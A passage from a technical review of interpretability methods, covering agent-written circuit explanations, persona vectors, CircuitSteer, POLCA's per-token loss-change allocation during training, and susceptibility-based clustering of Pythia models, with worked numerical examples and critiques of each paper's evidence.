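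This is close to the second and fifth steps of the pipeline, because the agent writes prompts to test a hypothesis and then revises the hypothesis. But this freedom did not consistently improve the results. On six published circuits, the agent's explanations matched the human ones about as often as explanations from a single pass over fixed experiments. Those experiments used ten altered prompts drawn at random from the task's dataset. Claude had also memorized the indirect-object circuit during training, including the index numbers of individual heads. Agreement with published work may therefore overstate what an agent learns from its own prompts, and could also hide an advantage of designing them.

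*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. Its agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, HyVE described the task correctly in 83% of cases. The best score for classifying components into five roles was 79%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role.

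The 83% result is encouraging for a pipeline that must describe clusters, although some of it may come from reading the examples rather than the circuit. A cluster of web text is also much messier than the output of a sorting program. Testing the explanations went less well. Code written with GPT-5.4 ran without errors only 52% of the time, and Khan and colleagues found that failures came more often from incomplete tests, broken code or unresolved hypotheses than from poor initial guesses.

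Neither agent finds circuits. Both explain components that somebody else has already located.

### Contrasts written from a trait description

Researchers studying personality traits already routinely have language models write contrastive prompts, following a method by Chen and colleagues for extracting "persona vectors". Given a trait such as empathy or sycophancy, a language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.

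In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five such pairs per trait, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions under each prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) did the same for 240 traits. A separate model usually judges whether the answers show the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, kept only answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The vector is then the average activation under the encouraging prompts minus the average under the discouraging ones.

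This is nearly the whole pipeline, which uses a judge's score in place of a right answer. It also seems fairly robust to which language model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) compared prompts from several models, including small open ones, and found that the resulting vectors worked well across them.

However, the result is a direction in activation space, not a circuit. It shows how the activations differ when the model expresses a trait, but not which components cause the difference or how they are connected. Prompts for finding a direction are easier to write, partly because the method averages activations over whole answers, so tokens don't have to line up and stray differences between answers tend to average out. Prompts that are good enough for a persona vector may be too loosely matched for circuit discovery.

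### When the contrast is badly matched

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how much a poor contrast affects edges and directions. Its method draws edges between sparse autoencoder features at different layers of Gemma-2-2B. An edge is present on a prompt if both features are active and point in roughly similar directions. The method subtracts each edge's frequency on contrasting prompts from its frequency on prompts that show the behaviour, and keeps the 30 edges with the largest difference in frequency. It then averages the directions of those edges' features into one vector per layer. Adding or subtracting these vectors while the model runs, called steering, should change the behaviour.

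The researchers kept the prompts that show the behaviour and changed only the contrasting ones. The original contrast for toxicity consisted of harmless web prompts. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions in which a person states an opinion, with contrasting questions in the same format. The table compares the results with those from the original contrast:

| Contrasting text | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: vector cosine | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: vector cosine | Sycophancy: reduction |
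|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample, same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| WikiText | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, switching to OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, left an edge overlap of 0.07, or only four shared edges between circuits of 30 edges each. The vectors remained fairly similar and still reduced toxicity, probably because different features can point in similar directions. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right edges.

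For sycophancy, the method failed completely when the contrast was ordinary text. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the contrast has to share the multiple-choice format, because otherwise features for answer options and questionnaires stand out as much as anything related to sycophancy. That can't be the full explanation, because a new sample in the same format also removed most of the effect, leaving a reduction of 0.014, which is below the 0.02 they treat as noise elsewhere.

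These results apply only indirectly to generated pairs. The method compares two sets of prompts rather than matched pairs, and Saadatinia and colleagues say that their edges only approximate causal influence. But a language model could easily introduce a similar mismatch, for instance by writing all the altered prompts in a more formal style. Asking it to edit one detail of an existing text would be safer than asking for a new one.

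### Who names the behaviour

Writing contrastive pairs automatically saves labour, but someone still has to choose what the pairs are about. Letting a language model choose may not help much if it suggests behaviours that researchers have already studied. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found that Claude could guess plausible explanations for circuits even when it showed no sign of remembering the published results.

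The description used to write the prompts can come from an unsupervised cluster. The gradients or activations of the model being studied would then determine which samples belong together, and the language model writing the prompts would only have to describe what they have in common. Most of the parts exist. Marks and colleagues produced thousands of clusters, HyVE can describe simple tasks from examples, and language models write usable contrasts for personality traits. But no published system appears to combine these steps by describing clusters of raw text, writing matched pairs for each and finding circuits from those pairs.

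Having a language model write contrastive pairs for each cluster would also introduce new errors. The cluster of samples that continue with "to" contained two kinds of sentence, which relied on different features. If the language model wrote pairs for only one kind, the resulting circuit could look cleaner than the one from raw text because it left out the other. Testing the circuit on every sample in the cluster would reveal this, but only if the test reports a result for each sample rather than an average.

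Clusters that nobody can describe are harder to handle, because the language model has no description to write pairs from. It could still make small edits to the samples and keep the edits that change the target model's prediction, but without a description it would be hard to tell which edits change the same fact.

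## Finding skills in the loss of single tokens during training

Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can use these checkpoints to measure how the loss on a particular sample changed as the model learned. If two samples depend on the same mechanism, the loss on both should fall when that mechanism forms. Researchers can therefore group samples by when their loss falls, without describing the behaviour or altering a prompt.

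Some mechanisms, such as induction heads, form during sudden drops in the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to use such drops to discover unknown skills. Their method, POLCA, looks for sudden changes that are invisible even in the loss of a single token.

### Sorting tokens by when they improve

The losses form a table with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares the rows by taking one token from each of 10,000 texts and using principal component analysis to plot how the whole list of losses changes during training. This shows how a model develops, but not which tokens to group together.

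Two papers group tokens by how their loss changes during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) sorts tokens by whether their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, stagnates, rises or falls. *Rho-1* (2024) measures each token's loss after every billion tokens of training and fits a straight line to the results. A token counts as improving if its line falls by more than 0.2, and as getting worse if it rises by more than 0.2. The paper splits the remaining tokens by whether their final loss is above or below the average. These categories are useful for selecting training data, but a straight line doesn't show when the model learned a token.

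*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* does estimate a date, from the sigmoid that it fits to each token's loss:

loss(t) ≈ c + d · [1 − σ(k(t − τ))]

Here σ rises from 0 to 1, c is the loss after the drop, d is the size of the drop and k is its steepness. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop. For a token whose loss falls from 6 to 1, τ is the step at which the fitted loss is 3.5.

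The dates seem fairly reproducible. In three training runs with different random seeds, the loss on the example tokens dropped at similar times. The researchers also used dates from one run of a 290-million-parameter model to choose training data. From step 2,000 on, they gave more weight to texts with many tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The loss on held-out text then fell 11% faster.

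However, tokens learned at the same time don't necessarily depend on the same skill. When the researchers aligned the drops in loss by τ, the drops had very similar shapes, whether the model had learned the tokens early or late. This helps explain scaling laws, but it leaves little besides learning time to distinguish one skill from another in a loss curve. For one analysis, they sorted tokens into 40 bins by learning time. With a million tokens, the average bin would contain 25,000, which surely depend on many different skills. The sigmoid also allows only one drop per token, so it can't describe a polygenic token whose loss dropped several times.

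### How sudden changes can cancel out

As in the quanta model, sudden drops in the loss of single tokens can average out to a smooth curve. Suppose four tokens each start with a loss of 4, and at each training step one of them drops to 0. Their average loss falls in a straight line, from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The same can happen within one token. Training moves the weights in many directions at once, and each part of the movement can raise or lower the token's loss. In this invented example, movement in direction A lowers the loss and movement in direction B raises it:

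| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change from direction A | 0 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Total change from direction B | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Loss on the token | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The token's loss falls by exactly 0.2 each time, although direction A contributed a sudden drop of 1.2 between checkpoints 1 and 2. The researcher can see that drop only by separating the two directions.

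### Dividing a change in loss among the weights

POLCA extends an earlier way of separating such contributions. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, which is short for Loss Change Allocation, divided each change in a network's loss among its individual weights:

L(θ_(t+1)) − L(θ_t) ≈ Σ_i g_i · (θ_(t+1),i − θ_t,i)

Here θ_t is the list of weights at step t, and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight i. If a weight with a gradient of −5 increases by 0.01, its share is −0.05, so its movement helped lower the loss. A weight that doesn't move gets a share of zero, however large its gradient.

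The shares add up to the total change only if the gradient stays constant during the step. Lan and colleagues therefore also computed gradients at the midpoint and end of each step, and used the average (g_start + 4g_middle + g_end)/6. If the sum of the shares still differed from the true change in loss by 0.001 or more, they divided the step further.

They applied this to small image classifiers and found that only 50% to 58% of the weights helped in a typical step. Most weights alternated between helping and hurting throughout training, so tracking a single weight is probably a poor way to find when a network learns a skill. Their method also used the loss on the whole training set, which doesn't show which samples improved.

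### How POLCA works

POLCA, or Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, makes three changes. It replaces individual weights with directions that can involve all the weights, it treats each sample separately, and it adds a correction for curvature. The procedure has five steps:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Exclude the directions already found, so that each new one is at right angles to them.
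2. Between every two checkpoints, estimate how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each sample.
3. Add up these changes over time. This gives a curve, called the projected loss, for every sample in every direction. Discard any direction in which the average projected loss rises over training.
4. In each remaining direction, discard the samples whose projected loss rises, then cluster the curves of the others.
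5. Look for sudden changes in the clustered curves.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose sharply curved directions because they expected them to correspond to boundaries between different predictions. But weights often bounce back and forth in the sharpest directions without making lasting progress, so the filter in the third step removes directions that do not help on average.

For a sample x and a direction b of length 1, the estimate in the second step is

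POLCA(x, b, t) = (b · g_t(x)) · s + ½ · λ_t(x, b) · s²

where s = b · (θ_(t+1) − θ_t) is the distance that the weights moved in direction b. The first term multiplies this distance by the slope of the sample's loss. The second term corrects for the change in slope along the way, using the curvature λ. With a slope of −0.4, a distance of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.6, the estimate is −0.4 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.25 = −0.125. Without the correction it would be −0.2.

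Computing the curvature for every sample would be too expensive, so Kangaslahti and colleagues approximate it from the curvature for the whole dataset X:

λ_t(x, b) ≈ λ_t(X, b) · [b · (g_(t+1)(x) − g_t(x))] / [b · (g_(t+1)(X) − g_t(X))]

If the slope on one sample changes twice as much as the average slope, the sample gets twice the average curvature. (This follows their derivation, since the formula in the main text has losses in place of gradients, apparently by mistake.) The approximation assumes that b is also an eigenvector of each sample's own Hessian, which they admit is unlikely. The second term makes little difference in practice.

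The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of similar curves and leaves out isolated ones. It requires a minimum cluster size, but not the number of clusters in advance. Each direction has its own clustering, so a token can belong to different groups in different directions. This is an advantage over the quanta method, which puts every sample in exactly one cluster.

### What counts as a breakthrough

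To date a breakthrough in a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This compares the change just after t with the change just before it. They average the dates over a cluster and call the breakthrough hidden if the average falls after the overall loss has flattened.

They describe the date as the start of a breakthrough, but when a loss falls, the formula finds the end of the drop. Suppose Δ is 100 and the loss at steps 900 to 1,300 is 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The expression equals −1 at step 1,000, where the drop starts, 0 at step 1,100, and its maximum of 1 at step 1,200, where the drop ends. A drop that began before the overall loss flattened out could therefore count as hidden if it ended afterwards.

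The formula also returns a date for every curve, even one without a sudden change. Pure noise would have its largest value at a random step, which in a long training run would usually be late enough to count as hidden. The share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs is therefore informative only when compared with the share for other directions.

### Recovering the carry in addition

The first experiment used sums of two three-digit numbers, for which the skills are known. They include predicting each digit of the answer (thousands, hundreds, tens and units) and carrying. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the thousands and tens digits depend on a carry, and the other two do not.

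Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters for 10,000 steps. They computed a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50, and tracked the loss on 5,000 digits from 1,250 sums every 20 steps. The filter in the method's fourth step removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 digits for each direction.

Clustering the raw loss curves gave two clusters, which largely separated the digits by position but not by whether they needed a carry. POLCA gave three clusters in each direction the paper shows. The first direction produced a cluster of thousands digits, and the second produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits needed a carry.

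The table below shows the cluster with the highest share of carries for each of several versions of the method. It leaves out clusters dominated by the thousands digit, where a carry means predicting 1 instead of 0. Recall is the share of digits with a carry that are in the cluster, not counting outliers. The last column gives the share of all clusters with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000.

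| Curves used for clustering | Share of carries | Recall | Hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Individual weights (LCA) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3% |
| POLCA without the second term | 0.95 | 0.77 | 31% |
| POLCA | 0.97 | 0.74 | 36% |

If the digits are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so the raw loss does hardly better than chance. POLCA does much better, but it also had far more chances to score well, because its score comes from the best cluster in any of up to 50 directions. The researchers needed the correct labels to identify that cluster. The version with individual weights had a similar advantage, since it used the 50 largest weights, but it reached only 0.79. So the number of attempts probably explains only part of the improvement.

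More surprisingly, random directions produced a cluster with 90% carries, although only 3% of their clusters had a hidden breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues take the high score as a sign that directions that take less compute to find might work for larger models. But it also suggests that a method can find the carrying skill without finding many late breakthroughs. The evidence that POLCA can separate skills is stronger than the evidence that each skill is learned suddenly at its own time.

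The arithmetic task was not a fully independent test either. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose their clustering settings, and chose Hessian directions over several alternatives, because they worked best on that task. With the same settings, the method might do less well on a second task with known skills.

### Clusters in English text

The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked 12,600 tokens every 200 steps. They discarded 4 of the 30 directions because the average projected loss rose.

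Clustering the raw loss again gave two clusters. One contained the filler that pads short texts to a fixed length. The other contained continuations of nouns that the model splits into several tokens, which was the only linguistic skill this approach found. Neither cluster showed a breakthrough except very early in training.

The projected losses gave more varied groups. In one direction, the clusters contained commas after parenthetical phrases, words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and repeated line breaks. Another direction separated nouns in noun phrases, the punctuation after noun phrases, and the word "of". For some of these clusters, the projected loss changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

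In a few directions, the projected loss on one cluster rose when it fell on another. One such pair consisted of appositive noun phrases, which rename the noun before them (as in "a diaeresis, a type of diacritic"), and other phrases that follow a comma. Averaging the loss over both clusters would hide these opposed changes. The model may have been learning to tell the two constructions apart, or a general shift towards one kind of prediction may have helped one cluster at the other's expense.

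The labels came from a program that tagged the part of speech of each token and the three before it. A label counted as simple if one or two tags covered at least 70% of a cluster. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result, because nobody knows which skills the model has. A cluster of line breaks would presumably get a simple label too, and five of the six directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues show have a cluster made up of line breaks or padding. Some labels also fit poorly. One of the three examples they give for appositive phrases is "this was changed to the current WMCN on July", which appears to be the start of a date. It would help to know how often random groups of tokens get a simple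 label.

The labelling procedure could find only grammatical patterns within four tokens. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many skills that people would recognise. A cluster of facts about chemistry, for instance, might have no consistent sequence of parts of speech.

### What a shared date can show

A different kind of experiment suggests that when a model learns a skill is related to the mechanism it uses. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracks the accuracy of nine models during training on 91 hand-made tasks, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form. It represents each task by a vector that summarises the model's activations when the model answers correctly. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar accuracy curves. For tasks that combine several simpler ones, the vectors and the curves of other tasks predicted between 68% and 84% of the variation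 in accuracy over training, depending on the model.

But similar timing doesn't imply shared machinery. The experiment used only about 20 checkpoints per model. Even if the 91 tasks were spread evenly over them, four or five would appear at each, so unrelated tasks must often share a checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints would reduce these coincidences but not remove them. If a model learns two mechanisms at the same time, their samples will have similar loss curves, and POLCA can separate them only if the learning moved the weights in different directions.

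Clustering can also separate samples that depend on the same mechanism. A model might use one mechanism for both common and rare words but learn the rare words much later. Loss on the two kinds of word would fall at different times, so the samples could be put in different clusters. The time when the loss falls may also be too late a date for the mechanism, if much of it forms earlier, as in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*.

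POLCA's need for checkpoints seriously limits its practical use. The arithmetic experiment took measurements at about 500 points in training, which is feasible for a model with 9 million parameters but not for most published models. Widely spaced checkpoints also make the estimates less accurate. Lan and colleagues needed extra gradients within single training steps, whereas POLCA estimates the change over 20 steps in arithmetic and 200 in English. The error is probably largest during a sudden change, when the gradient changes fastest.

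Like the quanta clusters, these groups of samples don't identify a circuit. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope that the directions will help locate mechanisms, but a direction can involve every weight in the model and may combine several concepts. One could test a direction by moving the trained weights back along it and checking whether loss rises more on the samples in its cluster than on others. Susceptibilities, which researchers have also tracked over training, connect samples to particular components more directly.

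## Finding structure through susceptibilities

Unlike POLCA, susceptibilities require only the trained model. A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if one sample had slightly more weight in the training data. Each sample has one susceptibility per component, and researchers can group samples with similar susceptibilities across components without choosing a behaviour or writing altered prompts.

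Retraining a model for every sample would take far too much compute. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field, and physicists can calculate it from the material's random fluctuations without applying a field. The paper applies the same idea to a trained network, using small random changes to its weights as the fluctuations.

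### Sampling near the trained weights

The first step is to draw many weight settings w from a distribution around the trained weights w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

L_n is the average loss on a set of n samples. The first term makes settings with a high loss unlikely, and nβ controls how unlikely. The second term keeps the draws close to the trained model, and γ controls how close. Without the second term, the draws could include models that work in completely different ways. In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is a distribution over weights that takes the data into account, and the second term makes this one a localised posterior.

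Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats a small step, which in its plain form is

w ← w − (ε/2) · [nβ · ∇L_n(w) + γ · (w − w*)] + √ε · noise

The gradient moves the weights towards a lower loss, the next term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them in random directions. After enough small steps, the weight settings along the way approximately follow the distribution. For Pythia-14M, an even smaller model from the same family as the one in the quanta experiments, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, saved 400 draws, 55 steps apart. They used nβ = 3, so if two settings are equally far from w* and one has an average loss 1 nat higher, it is e^−3, or about 5%, as likely as the other.

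The second step is to record an observable φ_C for a component C, such as an attention head. Here φ_C is L(w) − L(w*), the rise in the average loss when only the weights of C change and all others keep their trained values. The susceptibility of C for a sample with context x and next token y is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where ℓ_xy is the loss on the sample and L is the average loss. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to be high in the same draws.

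### A four-draw example

Suppose the trained model has an average loss of 3.0. Four draws change the weights of one component, with these invented effects on two samples, A and B:

| Draw | φ_C | L | Loss on A | A minus L | Loss on B | B minus L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 | −2.6 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 | −2.3 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | −2.0 | 2.2 | −1.1 |
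| 4 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | −1.7 | 2.1 | −1.3 |

The average of φ_C is 0.25, so the draws differ from it by −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. "A minus L" differs from its own average by −0.45, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.45. Multiplying these differences draw by draw and averaging the products gives a covariance of 0.0375, so the susceptibility for A is −0.0375. The same calculation for B gives +0.025.

If A had more weight in the training data, draws with a high loss on A would become less likely. These draws also have a high φ_C, so the average φ_C would fall, which is why the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues prove that, for a very small shift of the data towards a sample, χ is exactly the rate at which the average φ_C changes, divided by nβ.

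They say a component with a negative susceptibility "expresses" the continuation, because changes that damage the component also make that continuation less likely. A component with a positive susceptibility "suppresses" it, perhaps by favouring a different token. In the example, the component helps predict A and makes B less likely.

But a positive value does not always mean suppression, because the sample may just depend on the component less than most text does. Suppose the loss on a third sample is 1.0 in every draw, so the component has no effect on it. "Loss minus L" still falls as L rises, and the susceptibility is +0.0125. Baker and colleagues centre the values for each component before interpreting the signs, but this only sets zero at the average sample, so the ambiguity remains.

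### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers. Earlier studies had identified its induction circuit. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and made a table of susceptibilities, with a row for each sampled token and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer's columns.

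The first principal component accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the second component as linking repeated sequences in the text to the heads of the induction circuit. This component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance in the two layers, so the structure is a small departure from a response that nearly all samples share. Still, the method recovered the known induction circuit without contrastive pairs, whereas the quanta method handled induction poorly.

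The researchers did choose six patterns in advance, including word endings, spacing and induction. They interpreted each principal component by counting how many of its strongest tokens fitted each one.

Susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss on a token or with the change in that loss after ablating a head. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information. Most circuit research measures a component's importance by the effect of removing it, so a large susceptibility is weak evidence that a head is important in that sense.

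A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), repeated the measurements during training. Gordon and colleagues report that the average susceptibilities for patterns such as induction started small and grew quickly as the model developed. The follow-up also found a group of spacing tokens that formed a "fin" in a two-dimensional map of the samples.

### From nearest neighbours to 510 clusters

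Gordon and colleagues looked for groups in a much larger collection of text. They took 780,000 samples, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of The Pile, and computed susceptibilities for 32 components of Pythia-14M. They rescaled the values so that every component had the same spread. They then subtracted each sample's average over all components, because the response that the components share would otherwise dominate the distances between samples.

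They next connected each sample to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger connections to closer ones. Most unrelated samples therefore have no connection, whereas in gradient clustering they had a baseline affinity of about 0.5.

A good cluster in this graph has many connections inside it and few leading out, which conductance measures:

conductance(S) = weight of connections leaving S / total weight of connections of S's members

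For a group larger than half the graph, the denominator adds up the connections of the samples outside the group instead. Suppose the connections of a group's members add up to 200, counting each connection inside the group twice, once from each end. If connections leading outside the group account for 30 of the 200, the conductance is 30/200 = 0.15. A small group chosen at random has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all its connections lead outside it.

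To find a cluster, the algorithm starts from a random sample and follows connections at random, with a 0.1% chance of returning to the start at each step. It ranks samples by how often this walk would visit them, then cuts the list where the samples above the cut have the lowest conductance. It rejects a cluster that has fewer than 20 samples or more than 99% of the ranked samples. A cluster above the 99% limit usually means the walk began in the dense middle of the data. The algorithm then starts again from a sample it has not yet dealt with.

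This procedure doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. But as published, it accepts or rejects a group by its size, not its conductance, so a poorly separated group could also count as a cluster.

The result was 510 clusters with an average of 976 samples each. Together they cover at most 64% of the text.

### Sorting by function

If susceptibilities reflect how the model predicts a token, the same token should appear in different clusters when it has different functions. Gordon and colleagues found many examples of this. Asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. Opening and closing quotation marks are also in separate clusters, and so are the "00" in a time and the "00" in a hexadecimal number.

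A single cluster can also contain several different tokens. One contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. This is an improvement over the quanta clusters, where the samples in each cluster mostly shared one output token.

Gordon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 label the clusters and checked the labels by hand. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters in detail. In most of these, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the samples.

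But nearby words alone could make many of these distinctions. For example, grouping samples by the two preceding tokens would also separate a multiplication sign from italics. Many clusters come from a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, such as those for "Let" at the start of a problem and "True" or "False" at the end. This collection supplied one thirteenth of the samples, and its repetitive format makes coherent groups easy to find. Comparing the susceptibility clusters with clusters based only on neighbouring words would show how much the susceptibilities add.

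Some clusters seem to form sequences. HTML, for example, has clusters for the opening bracket, the tag name, the attributes and the closing tag. These follow the structure of the text, but the sequence alone doesn't show that the corresponding parts of the model pass information to one another.

### Matches with sparse autoencoders

A second test compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features. Gordon and colleagues had no autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the target token in at least 80% of the samples they checked. "Unusually active" meant roughly that the feature's activation on that token was in the top 10% of its values within a window of about 60 tokens.

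By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most matching features were active in less than 5% of samples from other clusters, so they were fairly specific.

Gordon and colleagues caution that this figure does not show a one-to-one correspondence between clusters and features. Several features are usually active on one token, while the clustering puts each sample in a single group. A feature may therefore match only one of several patterns behind a sample.

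The matching rule also measures the feature at the position of the target token, where the model has already read that token, whereas a susceptibility concerns how the model predicted the token from the text before it. A feature that recognises closing quotation marks could therefore match a cluster of predicted closing quotation marks even if it has no part in the prediction. There were also many candidates, with 32,768 features in each of three layers. The matches show that both methods sort tokens in similar ways, but this is weak evidence that they found the same mechanisms.

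### Patterns in the text and patterns in the model

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory of "modes", which are patterns in the text itself. The theory uses a table of the probability of each possible next token after each context, with a column for every context and a row for every token. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into pairs, each consisting of a pattern of contexts and the pattern of continuations that goes with it.

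Their toy example has three contexts in which a sentence has just ended. A capitalised word always follows the first context, a new line always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If the two are equally likely after the third, one mode combines all three contexts with both continuations. The other mode contrasts the first context with the second, and capitalised words with new lines. The third context has no part in this contrast because both continuations are equally likely after it.

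They show that a sample's list of susceptibilities is a weighted sum of responses to these patterns:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

The number s_αβ depends only on the text and measures how strongly context pattern α and continuation pattern β apply to the sample. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair, and χ̄ is the same for every sample. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their s values are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. If the model doesn't respond to a pattern, its susceptibilities can't separate samples that differ only in that pattern.

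This explains why the clusters make sense, but it also means they may reflect the text more than the model. In the formula, two samples can differ only through s, which doesn't depend on the model. The model determines how each pattern affects its components. If the text already contains well-separated groups, many models could preserve them, even if their mechanisms differ.

In one control, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to 0, which removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The algorithm still found 288 clusters, with an average of 567 samples each. Their tokens were less varied, with an average entropy of 0.94 compared with 1.23 for the original clusters. Opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separate.

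Using the posterior therefore seems to reveal distinctions that don't appear with Gaussian noise, though the noise still produced more than half as many clusters. But this control can't separate the influence of the text from that of the model, because the susceptibilities depend on the trained model's losses even with Gaussian noise. Repeating the clustering on an untrained network would be more informative. The results from early in training suggest that a model has to learn a pattern before it responds strongly to it, but they don't show whether one mechanism or several produce that response.

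### The loss kernel

A related measure drops the component and asks directly how the losses on two samples vary together. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) compares samples x and x′ by the covariance

K(x, x′) = Cov[ℓ_x(w), ℓ_x′(w)]

over draws near the trained weights. If both losses tend to rise in the same draws, the model's predictions are sensitive to the same changes in its weights.

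For very small changes, the loss on each sample changes almost linearly, with a slope given by its gradient. If the draws spread equally in every direction, with variance r², the covariance is about r² times the dot product of the two gradients. Gradient clustering uses the same dot product but first divides each gradient by its length. The localised posterior spreads further in directions where the average loss is flat, so it gives those directions more weight. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate for larger changes.

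If the trained weights are at a minimum, a sample's susceptibility mostly measures the curvature of its loss rather than the slope. The average loss rises whichever way the weights move from the minimum. The linear part of the sample's loss rises in one direction and falls in the opposite one, so it has no covariance with the average loss over evenly spread draws. Two samples could therefore have similar susceptibilities but different gradients.

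Leaving out components also makes it harder to trace results to a part of the model and requires much more computation for large collections. With 780,000 samples, a full loss kernel would have about 300 billion pairs, while a table of susceptibilities for 32 components has 25 million entries.

### Fewer clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis on five larger Pythia models:

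| Parameters | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million (the original model) | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Larger models had fewer clusters, even though they presumably have more skills. Gordon and colleagues give three possible reasons. The first is that sampling is harder when there are more weights, and they used 400 draws for every model although the largest has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The second is that distances between longer lists of susceptibilities are noisier. The third is that a larger model may respond to so many patterns that its clusters blur into one another.

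The clusters from larger models were still coherent, but most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. When Gordon and colleagues tested the original 510 clusters in the larger models' graphs, the clusters' conductance was well below 1 in every model, while random groups stayed close to 1. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one small model. The same result would be expected if they came from the text, since all the models learned from The Pile.

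The measurements also take a lot of compute, and the two largest models each needed 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days. Gordon and colleagues suggest breaking each list of susceptibilities into several overlapping patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. This might help with polygenic samples, which a single cluster can't represent properly.

### Changing the data to change the model

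Susceptibilities predict how a model would respond to different data, so researchers can test them by changing the data. Wang and Murfet call this "patterning". If a small change dh in the data changes the observables by χ · dh, the smallest change in the data that produces a desired effect dμ is

dh = χ† · dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which reverses the matrix χ as far as possible.

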